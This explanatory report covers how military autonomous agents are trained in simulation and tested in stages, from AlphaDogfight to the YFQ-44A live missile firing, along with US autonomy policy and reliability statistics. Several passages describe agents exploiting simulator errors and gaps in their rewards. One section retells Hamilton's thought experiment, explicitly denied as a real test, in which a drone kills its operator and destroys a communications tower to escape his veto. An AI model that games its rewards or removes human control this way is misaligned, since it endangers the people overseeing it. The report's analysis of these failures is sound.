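# Training Military Autonomous Agents in Simulation Before Live Trials: Staged Testing and Its Limits for Systems That May Use Force

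## What is being tested, and in what order

Military autonomous agents are programs that read their surroundings and choose what a vehicle does next. Armed forces train many of them in simulation, where a program can lose a fight thousands of times at almost no cost. They then test the software in stages, first on ground rigs, then in stand-in aircraft, fighters with a safety pilot aboard, uncrewed aircraft, and finally live missile firings. These stages produce different kinds of evidence, which officials must combine to decide whether to field a weapon.

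The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that the American company Anduril builds for the US Air Force, has gone through most of these stages. According to Anduril's account in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026), engineers ran Hivemind, a program from the software company Shield AI, in simulation and then on real hardware on the ground before it first flew the jet in early 2026. The jet also carried a dummy missile so that testers could check its handling, and they rehearsed the operator's commands to the aircraft and weapon in a simulated environment. In July 2026 it fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the target as "digital", meaning that there was no physical object to hit. The missile was inert, according to Stassis (2026)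 in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. Since it flew, it presumably had a motor but no warhead.

### The layers of an uncrewed combat aircraft

The YFQ-44A is one of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, or CCAs, which are semi-autonomous jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Such an aircraft combines several systems, and a test of one can reveal little about the others. The flight controls keep the aircraft stable and turn a command such as "climb and turn left" into movements of the control surfaces. The mission autonomy software sits above the flight controls and decides tactics and tasks, such as how to approach a target or when to break off. Sensors supply data to both, though the aircraft can also receive a target over a data link as a track, a running estimate of where an object is and where it is heading. The weapon has its own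 guidance after launch. A human operator gives the orders from the ground or from the cockpit of another fighter.

The July shot used all of these layers but did not test them equally. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, quotes Anduril's account, in which the company's mission software, Lattice, received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. This mainly tested the connections from track to software, from operator to aircraft and from aircraft to missile. The account mentions no opponent to outmanoeuvre and no target that the software had to find.

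Lattice, not Hivemind, also handled the shot. The Air Force deliberately made the mission software interchangeable by having its contractors build to a common architecture called A-GRA. Software from RTX Collins flies on the other CCA, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Shield AI's flies on the YFQ-44A. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents this as a demonstration that mission software can be separated from the vehicle. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) describes a single flight that used both Hivemind and Lattice. Interchangeable software helps a buyer who wants competition, but it makes test results harder to attribute. Hours flown under Lattice provide evidence about the airframe, its flight controls and Lattice, but almost no evidence about the tactics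 Hivemind would choose. A claim that "the YFQ-44A" passed some test is therefore incomplete without the name and version of the software aboard.

### Agents, episodes and rewards

The agent belongs to the mission layer. Engineers can write its rules by hand, let it learn them, or mix the two. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, covers both approaches. The Air Force's release on the July shot does not state how much of the aircraft's software was learned.

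Agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Suppose two simulated fighters start five kilometres apart. Several times a second, the agent receives a list of numbers (its speed and height, the bearing of the other aircraft) and returns stick and throttle positions. The fight stops when one aircraft is hit, when one strikes the ground, or after three minutes. Each complete run is called an episode. The designers assign a numerical reward to what happens in it, perhaps plus one for a win, minus one for a loss, and small amounts for getting behind the opponent. A training program then adjusts the agent over a very large number of episodes so that the average total reward per episode rises. This process does not account for anything the designers leave out. If the reward includes no penalty for near-collisions, and no other rule forbids them, the agent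 may learn to fly in ways that cause them.

How far the result holds outside the simulator depends on fidelity, meaning how closely the simulator reproduces the real thing for a stated purpose. For example, a model that gets turn rates right but radar wrong may be good enough for a close-range gun fight and badly misleading for a long-range missile shot. Engineers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the difference between how an agent behaves or performs in simulation and in the real world.

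### The stages

Testing starts in fast, simplified simulation, then moves to high-fidelity simulation, which gives up some speed for more detail. *Modeling and simulation allows weapon system to be explored in extreme*, an Air Force Test Center article by Cloys, describes an American model of enemy air defences that can do either. It runs faster than real time for planning, or in real time with human operators and actual hardware connected to it. The article also mentions a digital test environment, under development at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, in which agents train and fight against simulated opponents.

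Two kinds of ground test follow. Software-in-the-loop tests run the flight software in a simulated world, and hardware-in-the-loop tests add the real computers and electronics. The software may then fly on a surrogate, a cheaper or better understood aircraft that stands in for the intended one. The YFQ-42A's autonomy core flew on the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, before the new jet existed, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force conducts first flight of YFQ-42A fighter drone*. The software may also fly on a crewed aircraft with a safety pilot, who can take control at any moment. The best-known example is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force rebuilt for research. Many flights also use run-time assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor overrides the agent when it is about to cross a safety limit.

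Test teams count these flights in test points. A test point is one planned condition or manoeuvre, and one flight usually contains many. The counts in the table are rough orders of magnitude because programmes seldom publish exact figures. Anduril, for example, describes "countless" software-in-the-loop runs in the ASDNews text.

| Stage | What is real | What is simulated | Rough number of trials | Question it answers |
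|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulation | The agent | Aircraft, sensors, weapons and opponents, in simplified form | Millions of episodes or more | Can the agent learn the task at all? |
| High-fidelity simulation | The agent, sometimes human pilots in simulators | The same things in detail | Thousands of runs | Does the behaviour survive a more faithful model? |
| Software-in-the-loop | The software that will fly | Onboard computers, aircraft, surroundings | Thousands of runs | Do the programs work together? |
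| Hardware-in-the-loop | Flight software, computers, electronics | The aircraft's motion, surroundings, targets | Far fewer, as planned events | Does the software keep time on the real machine? |
| Surrogate aircraft | Air, weather, radio links, a stand-in aircraft | Usually weapons, often opponents | Tens of flights | Does software that worked on the ground work in the air? |
| Aircraft with a safety pilot | A fighter, sometimes a crewed opponent | Weapons and their effects | Tens of flights, many test points in each | Can the agent manoeuvre hard without endangering people? |
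| Uncrewed flight | The intended aircraft | Usually weapons and targets | Tens of flights, more as the fleet grows | Do this airframe and this software work together? |
| Weapon release | Aircraft, missile, the launch | Often the target | One to a handful of shots | Does the chain from track to launch hold? |
| Operational testing | Typical users, near-final equipment | Enemy forces that a range cannot supply | Tens of missions | Is the system fit for combat? |
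| Use | Everything, including the enemy | Nothing | No planned number | Were the earlier assumptions right? |

Everything above the operational row is broadly developmental testing, in which testers look for faults and check the system against its specifications. In operational testing, ordinary users work with the system in realistic conditions. Simulation continues throughout. A live-virtual-constructive test combines real vehicles, simulators with people in them and computer-generated forces in one exercise. Firing a real missile at a digital target is a small example of this mixture.

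### Why this order

Simulation comes first mainly because a simulated crash wastes only a moment of computing, while a real one destroys an aircraft and may kill someone. A design is also easiest to change before anyone has built it, as a technical adviser at the Test Center says in Cloys's article. Autonomous systems call for further caution because, as the Department of Defense guidebook warns, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester when no operator is in continuous control. These people need evidence before the first flight.

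Simulation is cheap, but test teams still fly the aircraft because every simulator contains assumptions that flight can show to be false. Cloys describes how this works at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In the mid-2000s, engineers in the control room of the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, became able to feed the aircraft's measured state and commands into a computer model and compare the model's output with the aircraft's behaviour shortly after each manoeuvre. By the late 2010s, the control room for the F-22 fighter could make the comparison while the pilot was still flying the manoeuvre. Engineers can move on quickly if the model's prediction matches the aircraft's behaviour, and can stop before they lose the aircraft if it doesn't.

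The method depends on having a prediction worth comparing. Physics gives a good prediction of how an airframe responds to a command, but there is no comparable prediction of what an enemy pilot will do, and on a test range the opponent is a colleague or another program. Flight tests are therefore much better at exposing wrong assumptions about air, computers and radio links than wrong assumptions about the enemy. Some wrong assumptions about the enemy can go undetected through every row of the table and not be really tested until combat. The guidebook notes a related problem with black-box components, whose performance is unknown in scenarios that nobody has tested.

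Programmes also do not require a system to pass each stage before it moves to the next. The Air Force ordered both CCAs into production in June 2026. The YFQ-44A fired its first missile a month later, and the YFQ-42A's first shot became public only on 30 November, in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). A bad result from either shot could hardly have informed the decision to buy, and would probably have led to repairs and a delay instead.

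### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

American policy classifies armed systems by who picks the target. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a binding Department of Defense directive, calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a person. This class includes "operator-supervised" systems, which an operator can monitor and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but "any aircraft of this model" does not.

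The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these classes with more familiar phrases: a human is "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. It also notes that the definitions depend on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. An agent that could beat any pilot would therefore still be part of a semi-autonomous weapon if a person chose each opponent, while a fairly simple gun that fires at anything flying towards a ship fast enough is autonomous.

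The Air Force describes both CCAs as semi-autonomous. The AIM-120 missile they fire is also semi-autonomous, because the directive puts "fire and forget" missiles in that class as long as an operator has selected the target. The X-62A has flown its mock combat unarmed, and the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. An agent that exists only in a simulator is not a weapon system. Among systems already in service, the clearest autonomous ones are defensive, such as a warship's close-in gun in its automatic mode. Turkey's Kizilelma and Australia's MQ-28, two uncrewed jets that fired missiles at physical target drones in December 2025, come under their own countries' rules. How the American definitions would class them depends on who chose the drone as the target, not on whether the missile hit it.

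The directive still allows the software in a "semi-autonomous" system to find, track and identify potential targets, rank those already selected and time the shot. The Air Force makes a stricter promise for CCAs, that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon. Yet in the same release General Dale White, who manages the programme, says the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if the operator orders the attack and the software carries out the steps. How much the operator decides then depends on how wide the parameters are, and the release gives no figure for that.

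The label also depends on intended use. The department treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous when deciding which systems need senior approval, so a software change alone could move an aircraft from one class to the other. The policy may also be changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reports a revised targeting doctrine in which AI is expected to initiate actions while humans monitor. A Spanish version of the story, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

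### Who publishes the evidence

Most of the public evidence on staged testing is American and concerns aircraft, with far less on ground vehicles, boats or other countries' programmes. Much of it comes from developers. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) announces that the software completed all the test points required of it. ASDNews carried Anduril's text on the flight, and The Aviationist's report quotes the same wording about ground tests, so agreement among the three publications reflects the claims of two companies with a commercial interest. Their announcements are decent evidence that a flight took place but poor evidence of how well the software flew, because "all test points" means little without the list of points and the standard for passing each one. The Air Force also has an interest in the results, and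 its release on the July firing does not report how close the missile came to its digital target.

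## Simulated combat: how agents are trained and scored

Developers publish far more about how they train agents in simulation than about how those agents later fly. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of an agent that Lockheed Martin built for a 2020 contest between simulated F-16s, and includes the equations for its rewards. Much of this section uses that agent as its example because its public description is unusually complete.

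### One fight, step by step

Each episode begins with two simulated aircraft in the air, and choosing their starting positions is part of the training. Lockheed's engineers began many fights with one aircraft inside the other's gun range. An agent that has to reach that range on its own rarely scores, so it has little to learn from.

The agent then receives the state. For Lockheed's agent, this was its own position, speed, attitude, fuel and thrust, and the opponent's position, speed, attitude and remaining "health", all without sensor error. The agent returned an action of four numbers, one each for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. Its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, was a neural network, which is a very large formula whose numbers the training program can adjust. The simulator moved both aircraft forward by a fiftieth of a second, calculated a reward, and the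 cycle began again. A fight could last 300 simulated seconds, so one episode could contain 15,000 decisions.

Training looks for the policy with the highest average discounted return, which is the sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lockheed set it at 0.99. At 50 decisions a second, a reward two seconds ahead keeps only 37% of its value, and one ten seconds ahead keeps less than 1%. A win half a minute away has almost no influence on such an agent, so its designers have to reward progress along the way. Lockheed also trained a second network, a "policy selector", which switched among three separately trained fighting styles ten times a second. Because the selector's steps were five times longer, the same discount factor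 took five times as long to reduce a reward's value by the same amount.

The learning itself happens in the policy update. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a Swiss group that includes researchers from the defence agency armasuisse, use a common method called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Their program flies a batch of simulated fights and records every state, action and reward. A second network, the critic, estimates the return that the agent could expect from each state. The difference between what followed an action and what the critic expected is the action's advantage, A. The program then adjusts the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely, by maximising the average of

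min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The "clip" limits how far one batch can move the policy. Suppose that ε is 0.2, and that the agent turned hard left 10% of the time in some situation and did better than expected. The program gains nothing by raising that probability above 12%. It then throws the batch away and flies another one with the new policy.

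Lockheed used a different method, soft actor-critic, which stores up to five million past steps for reuse. It also adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour so that the agent keeps trying alternatives. Each fighting style took up to a month to train.

### Rewards and the tactics they produce

Under the contest's scoring, an agent scored no points until its nose pointed within one degree of the opponent at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet. An untrained agent can fly for a very long time without doing that once, so engineers often add smaller rewards for progress toward the goal, a practice called reward shaping. Their choice of rewards also favors certain tactics, sometimes unintentionally.

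In this invented example, an agent can fight in three ways. If it makes a head-on pass, it wins 65% of fights, loses 30%, and comes within 500 feet of the opponent in 80%. If it works round to the opponent's tail, it wins 45%, loses 15%, and comes that close in 10%. If it keeps away, it loses 5% and never wins or comes that close. All other fights are draws, worth zero. The table gives the average reward per fight, ignoring the discount.

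| Reward rule | Head-on pass | Round to the tail | Keep away | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win +1, loss −1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.05 | Head-on pass |
| Win +1, loss −2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 | Round to the tail |
| Win +1, loss −5 | −0.85 | −0.30 | −0.25 | Keep away |
| Win +1, loss −1, and −0.5 for coming within 500 feet | −0.05 | 0.25 | −0.05 | Round to the tail |

The aircraft and opponent are the same in every row. A commander who cares strongly about getting the aircraft back might well write the third rule, but the resulting agent would not fight.

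Lockheed's engineers used this effect on purpose. They rewarded one style for pointing at the opponent from behind, and it learned patient pursuit. They rewarded the other two for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and both learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. These two differed mainly in how distance affected their reward. The "aggressive" style received twice as much for a firing position at 1,000 feet as for one at 2,900 feet, while distance made no difference for the "conservative" style. The aggressive style went for the damaging close shots even when they left it open to a counter-move, while the conservative one held a firing position even when it scored slowly.

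Selmonaj and colleagues give an agent between 1 and 2 points for destroying an opponent. They deduct 2 points for being destroyed, 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft and 5 for leaving the map. They chose a 5-point penalty so that an agent that shoots down two opponents and then flies off the map still gets a negative score.

Such sums are easy to get wrong. The group intends its reward for a kill to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but the printed formula adds the fraction of ammunition already used, so the same kill earns more when the agent has used more ammunition. The error may be only in the paper. If it were also in the program, it would train the agent to waste ammunition, and the scores would not reveal the problem.

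### Choosing opponents

The simplest opponents follow fixed rules. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes several that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built for the same contest. "Zombie" flew straight and level like a cruise missile. "Bud" recognised the state of the fight and gave a scripted response. A scripted agent might, for instance, slow down sharply when an opponent closes from behind, so that the opponent overshoots. Opponents like these give a consistent measure of progress, but an agent can learn the one sequence of moves that beats the script and little else.

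In self-play, the agent fights copies of itself. APL's program kept a store of frozen past versions and trained the newest version against them. When the newest version reached a set win ratio, the program added a copy of it to the store and began training the next one. The opponents therefore improved along with the agent, without anyone having to write better scripts.

A known weakness of self-play is that an agent can go in circles. It learns to beat its latest copy, forgets how to beat an older one, and later relearns that but forgets something else. A league reduces this problem by keeping many different opponents in training. Lockheed's agent trained against itself and thirty other opponents, including its earlier versions, its own component styles, and imitations of rival teams' agents. It fought more often against the opponents that still gave it trouble, but the program kept each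 opponent's share of the fights between 0.2% and 11.7% so that none disappeared from training.

APL ranked its agents by Elo, the rating system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. The ratings only compare members of the same pool. If all of them descend from one ancestor and none has tried a certain manoeuvre, the ratings can climb for weeks while every agent remains unable to counter it.

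Selmonaj and colleagues train agents on a curriculum of five increasingly difficult levels. The opponent hovers in place at the first level, moves at random at the second, and follows hand-written combat rules at the third. At the fourth it uses the policy learned at the third level, and at the fifth it uses a mixture of policies from all the earlier levels.

The two AlphaDogfight papers disagree about how much designers should shape rewards. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage unintended behaviour and rule out some good solutions in advance, and that a well-designed curriculum can make shaping unnecessary. Pope and colleagues chose shaping because their simulator was slow and because it let them build in what fighter pilots know. Their tests lean towards shaping. When they kept only the gun terms in the selector's reward, it finished 300 test fights with 91 more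 wins than losses, compared with 134 more for the version they entered in the contest. The two versions were also trained differently, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### AlphaDogfight, 2020

Before paying for flights, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials from September 2019 to August 2020 to find out whether a program could learn close-range air combat. It chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Their agents fought agents from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in two early rounds and one another in a third. The public final took place online from 18 to 20 August.

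The fights were one against one, with guns only. An aircraft lost health while it was inside the opponent's firing cone and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. It lost health at a rate of (3,000 − d)/2,500 per second, where d is the distance in feet, so the rate was highest at 500 feet and fell to zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft also lost the fight if it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet.

Heron, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed by 16 kills to 4 in the last match between programs. Its agent then fought a human F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who flew with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick. Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course, according to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. During the match he said, "Standard things we do as fighter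 pilots are not working" (Fortune, 2020). The agent won all five fights, and Banger never fired a shot.

Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons course 5–0. Both agents won all five fights against a human pilot, even though one had just beaten the other in four fights out of five. Five fights were evidently too few to show how far ahead of a pilot either agent was. The conditions probably also favoured any competent program.

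Accounts of the training volume differ. DIGIT gives "over 4 billion simulations" for Heron's agent, while the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) has the competitors practising in "thousands of simulations". The larger figure most likely counts decisions, not fights. It was usually said to equal about twelve years of flying, and four billion decisions at ten a second would take between twelve and thirteen years. Four billion fights in twelve years would last only about a tenth of a second each. Pope and colleagues describe a single training run of tens of thousands of engagements, which could contain hundreds of millions of decisions.

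Heron's agent won with a tactic that pilots avoid. It turned towards the enemy at once, flew straight at it while firing, and broke away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. With this tactic, it scored 213 kills for 16 losses against other programs, by the Center for Public Integrity's count. Several features of the simulator made the tactic more effective than it would be in real flight.

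The agent knew exactly where its opponent was. Aviation Today (2020) reports that Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast, warned that perfect information about both aircraft never occurs in actual combat. DeMay and colleagues also list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features. This information mattered most in a head-on pass, in which both aircraft can score and the steadier aim wins. At an assumed closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, the aircraft cross the whole scoring zone, from 3,000 feet to 500, in about 1.7 seconds. A program with exact positions and 50 actions a second can correct its aim more than 80 times in that time, while a pilot can make only a few corrections.

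The gun was also simplified. Damage depended only on where the aircraft's nose pointed, and the simulator did not model shells in flight. With a real gun, the shooter has to aim ahead of a crossing target because shells take time to arrive.

The scoring that Pope and colleagues describe also includes no penalty for a near-collision. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit the angles from which they may fire. Banger began by following those rules, and the agent took advantage of his habits. Some of this was fair, since a wartime enemy would not follow American training rules either. But according to the Center for Public Integrity, pilots also keep their distance because one who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck his own engine. That danger is the same in war, and the 5–0 score does not show how many of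 those passes the agent would have survived.

Heron's agent had some disadvantages. It had to stay within the F-16's real acceleration limits and, unlike Banger, it could not learn during the match. Banger lasted longer in each successive fight, and in the last one he survived the first passes by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the turn. A longer series might have gone differently, though he was still far from winning.

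DARPA's officials drew different conclusions from the contest. Its acting deputy director, David Honey, said at the event that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, said that even a perfect system would take about ten years to reach a combat fighter such as the F-15 or F-16. DARPA (2020) described the next step as tests on actual aircraft that would also measure how far pilots trusted the software. The contest better supports Javorsek's caution. It showed that reinforcement learning could produce a very strong player of this game in under a year, which was new and important, but the game left out most of what makes air combat hard.

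### Missiles, other aircraft and cheaper simulators

Later studies have moved to other kinds of combat. In August 2026, Sun and Tan released an open-source simulator (*BVR Sim*) for combat beyond visual range, where aircraft find each other by radar and fire guided missiles. Sun works at a university in Beijing and Tan at China's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an.

Every 0.4 seconds, the agent picks a change of heading, height and speed, and decides whether to fire. A conventional flight controller, tuned to the type of aircraft, moves the control surfaces to make these changes. If the agent fires, the simulator's logic picks the target and the missile.

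This division let Sun and Tan test whether tactics learned in one aircraft work in another. They trained an agent with PPO on the F-16 only, against an opponent with fixed rules, and then froze it. The frozen agent flew 960 episodes in each of five aircraft models, first with that model's controller settings and then with the F-16's.

| Aircraft | Win rate with its own controller settings | Win rate with the F-16's settings |
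|---|---|---|
| F-16 (used in training) | 52.81% | 53.13% |
| F-15 | 47.40% | 24.90% |
| F/A-18 | 22.00% | 1.88% |
| F-22 | 80.11% | 0.00% |
| F-4N | 32.47% | 26.04% |
| Mean of the four unseen aircraft | 45.50% | 13.21% |

The tactics were identical in both columns, but in the F-22 the agent won four fights in five with the right controller and none with the wrong one. An agent's poor result may therefore come from its controller, and a good one may be due largely to the aircraft. The agent did much better in the F-22, which it had never flown, than in the F-16 it had trained on. A hand-written set of rules also did best in the F-22. Both entries in the F-16 row use the same settings, so the difference between them, only about three fights in 960, indicates how much results vary by chance.

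Training on all five aircraft raised the overall mean from 46.96% to 55.29%. Sun and Tan do not present the experiment as a comparison of learning methods, because only the totals survive, with no record of individual episodes. The radar and missile models are simplified and based on public data, while weather, terrain, communications, countermeasures and electronic warfare are missing or incomplete. Sun and Tan state that the simulator is not meant for operational combat modelling. Testing on "unseen" aircraft is also a limited test of generalization, since all five aircraft are models in one simulator and the agent was never used outside it.

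Such tools are attractive because they are fast. BVR Sim runs a one-against-one fight about 104 times faster than real time on a desktop processor. Sun and Tan also trained pairs of aircraft for about 22.5 million steps, or about 104 days of simulated time. At the speed they measured for fights of that size, a single process would need less than two days. But they ran each learning method only once, and they treat the rising rewards as a sign that the software works, not as proof that the pairs learned to cooperate.

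Researchers disagree about how much realism to give up for speed and flexibility. Selmonaj and colleagues hold every aircraft at a constant height and give the agents perfect information. They argue that this simplification preserves positioning and timing, which matter most in their study. However, their agents can't learn to dive for speed, and they never face an opponent that does.

*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, presents Tunnel, a simulator with fewer than 300 lines of code in which an agent must fly an F-16 down a corridor about 1.5 nautical miles long without touching the walls. Search argues that sensors and their software change so quickly that trying to copy them exactly is "a losing strategy", and that testers need a simulator they can alter within days. He also points out that the agents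 flown on the X-62A, a modified F-16, received the opponent's state as data, possibly in fewer than 100 numbers. The agents therefore still had perfect information in live flight, as they did in 2020. Real sensors could deliver megabits every second, and someone would have to decide how to process that data before an agent could use it.

Search is probably right that a simulator that takes months to change will lag behind the equipment. But a simple simulator contains more errors, and those errors bias what the agent learns.

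### How agents exploit errors

A training program makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned more reward, whether the reward came from sound tactics or from a mistake in the simulator. Suppose a flight model is accurate in ordinary flight but gives the aircraft too little drag in very tight turns. An agent that tries such a turn keeps more speed than it should, wins more often and turns that way again. After enough episodes, it may spend much of each fight in the tight turns where the model is wrong. A human test pilot in the same simulator might never turn that tightly, or might notice that the aircraft felt odd.

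The same thing happens when a reward leaves something out. Heron's head-on passes are a fair example, even though no software was faulty. The scoring gave points for damage at close range and deducted none for the risk of collision, so the agent found the tactic that scored best.

Small computing details can also affect results. Lockheed's engineers found that their agent sometimes lost fights it should have won when they ran it on a different type of graphics processor. Given the same inputs, the network's outputs differed by about one part in a million, which over thousands of decisions was enough to change the aircraft's path. The engineers suspected differences in rounding but didn't confirm this. They dealt with the problem by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the actions to two. Although the agent hadn't exploited anything in this case, some of its wins had depended on conditions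 that no opponent or pilot would recognise as part of the fight.

The best-known story about reward exploitation in a weapon describes a simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites. In his account, a human operator sometimes refused permission to attack, which deprived the drone of points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The story was widely reported as a real test. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, that he had been describing a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The Air Force also denied running one.

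The story therefore provides no evidence about what any agent has done. It is sound as a thought experiment, but it requires a specific set-up. The simulator must contain an operator the agent can attack, the attack must remove the veto while leaving the points available, and there must be no penalty large enough to deter it. The simulators in this section contain no operator, and in BVR Sim the agent doesn't choose its own target. An agent can exploit only what its simulator represents, so more mundane faults are likelier, such as a tactic that depends on flawless radar.

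### What a simulated win rate measures

An 80% win rate in simulation means that one version of an agent beat certain opponents 80% of the time, from certain starting positions, in one model of the world. Changing any of these conditions can change the win rate a great deal, as the difference between the F-22 and F/A-18 did in Sun and Tan's results.

Lockheed's experience shows how much an agent's score depends on its opponents. To choose its entry for the final, the team tested 13 versions over 300 fights each against three opponents it had built: an early version of the agent and two of its component styles. The chosen version won 191 fights, lost 57 and drew the rest, but then won 4 out of 20 against Heron's agent. Lockheed had picked the three opponents for their resemblance to rivals' earlier agents, but none of them fought like Heron's. The in-house tests still had some value, since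 Lockheed finished second of eight.

Simulator errors are a more serious problem when the same simulator both trains and scores the agent. Suppose one tactic would win 50% of fights both in reality and in the simulator, while another would win only 30% of real fights but wins 70% in the simulator because of an error in the missile model. Training will select the second tactic, and a test in the same simulator will confirm the 70% win rate. Even a million test fights would not correct the error, because repetition reduces only chance variation. The more tactics the training program tries, the more likely it is to find one that benefits from such an error. A high score from the simulator that trained the agent is therefore weaker evidence of real performance than the same score for a tactic developed outside that simulator.

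Testing the agent in a second simulator helps to the extent that the second one has different errors. Many simulators exist, but their errors differ less often than one might expect. The AlphaDogfight simulator and BVR Sim come from different countries and model different weapons, yet both use the open-source program JSBSim to calculate how their aircraft move. An agent moved from one to the other would encounter new missiles and a new radar, but both simulators may well make some of the same mistakes about how an F-16 flies.

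## What a count of simulated or live trials can prove

An agent that fails occasionally will often pass a short series of trials by luck, so a clean record doesn't show that its failure rate is zero. The record does limit how high the failure rate could plausibly be, and that limit falls as the number of trials without a failure grows.

### The bound from a clean record

Let p be the probability that the agent fails in any one trial. Suppose that p stays the same throughout and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next. The agent then gets through n trials without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any value of p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

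(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the agent's true failure rate were higher than the bound, it would complete all n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the testers knew beforehand.

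| Clean trials | 95% bound on the failure rate | Chance that an agent failing 1% of the time has a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 13% | 81% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Practically none |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | Practically none |

The two smallest counts are realistic for live tests. The X-62A's dogfight tests took 21 flights, and Have Remy, another American flight-test project, flew about 100 test points. Even if all 21 X-62A flights had been free of failures, they could not have ruled out a failure rate of one in eight. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if it fails once and the testers continue with the same software.

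The same arithmetic is well known for self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to assess those rates. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the car-safety standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set the distance a test fleet must drive.

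Butler and Finelli of NASA made the argument for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common requirement for flight-critical software is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that, at that rate, testers would wait over a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

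Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) reaches a similar result by calculating the chance that software that has not yet failed will keep running without failure. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the software, the chance of another t hours without failure after T hours without failure is T/(T + t). The software therefore has an even chance of running for another T hours without failure. To be 95% sure of the next ten hours, the observer needs to have seen 190 hours without failure.

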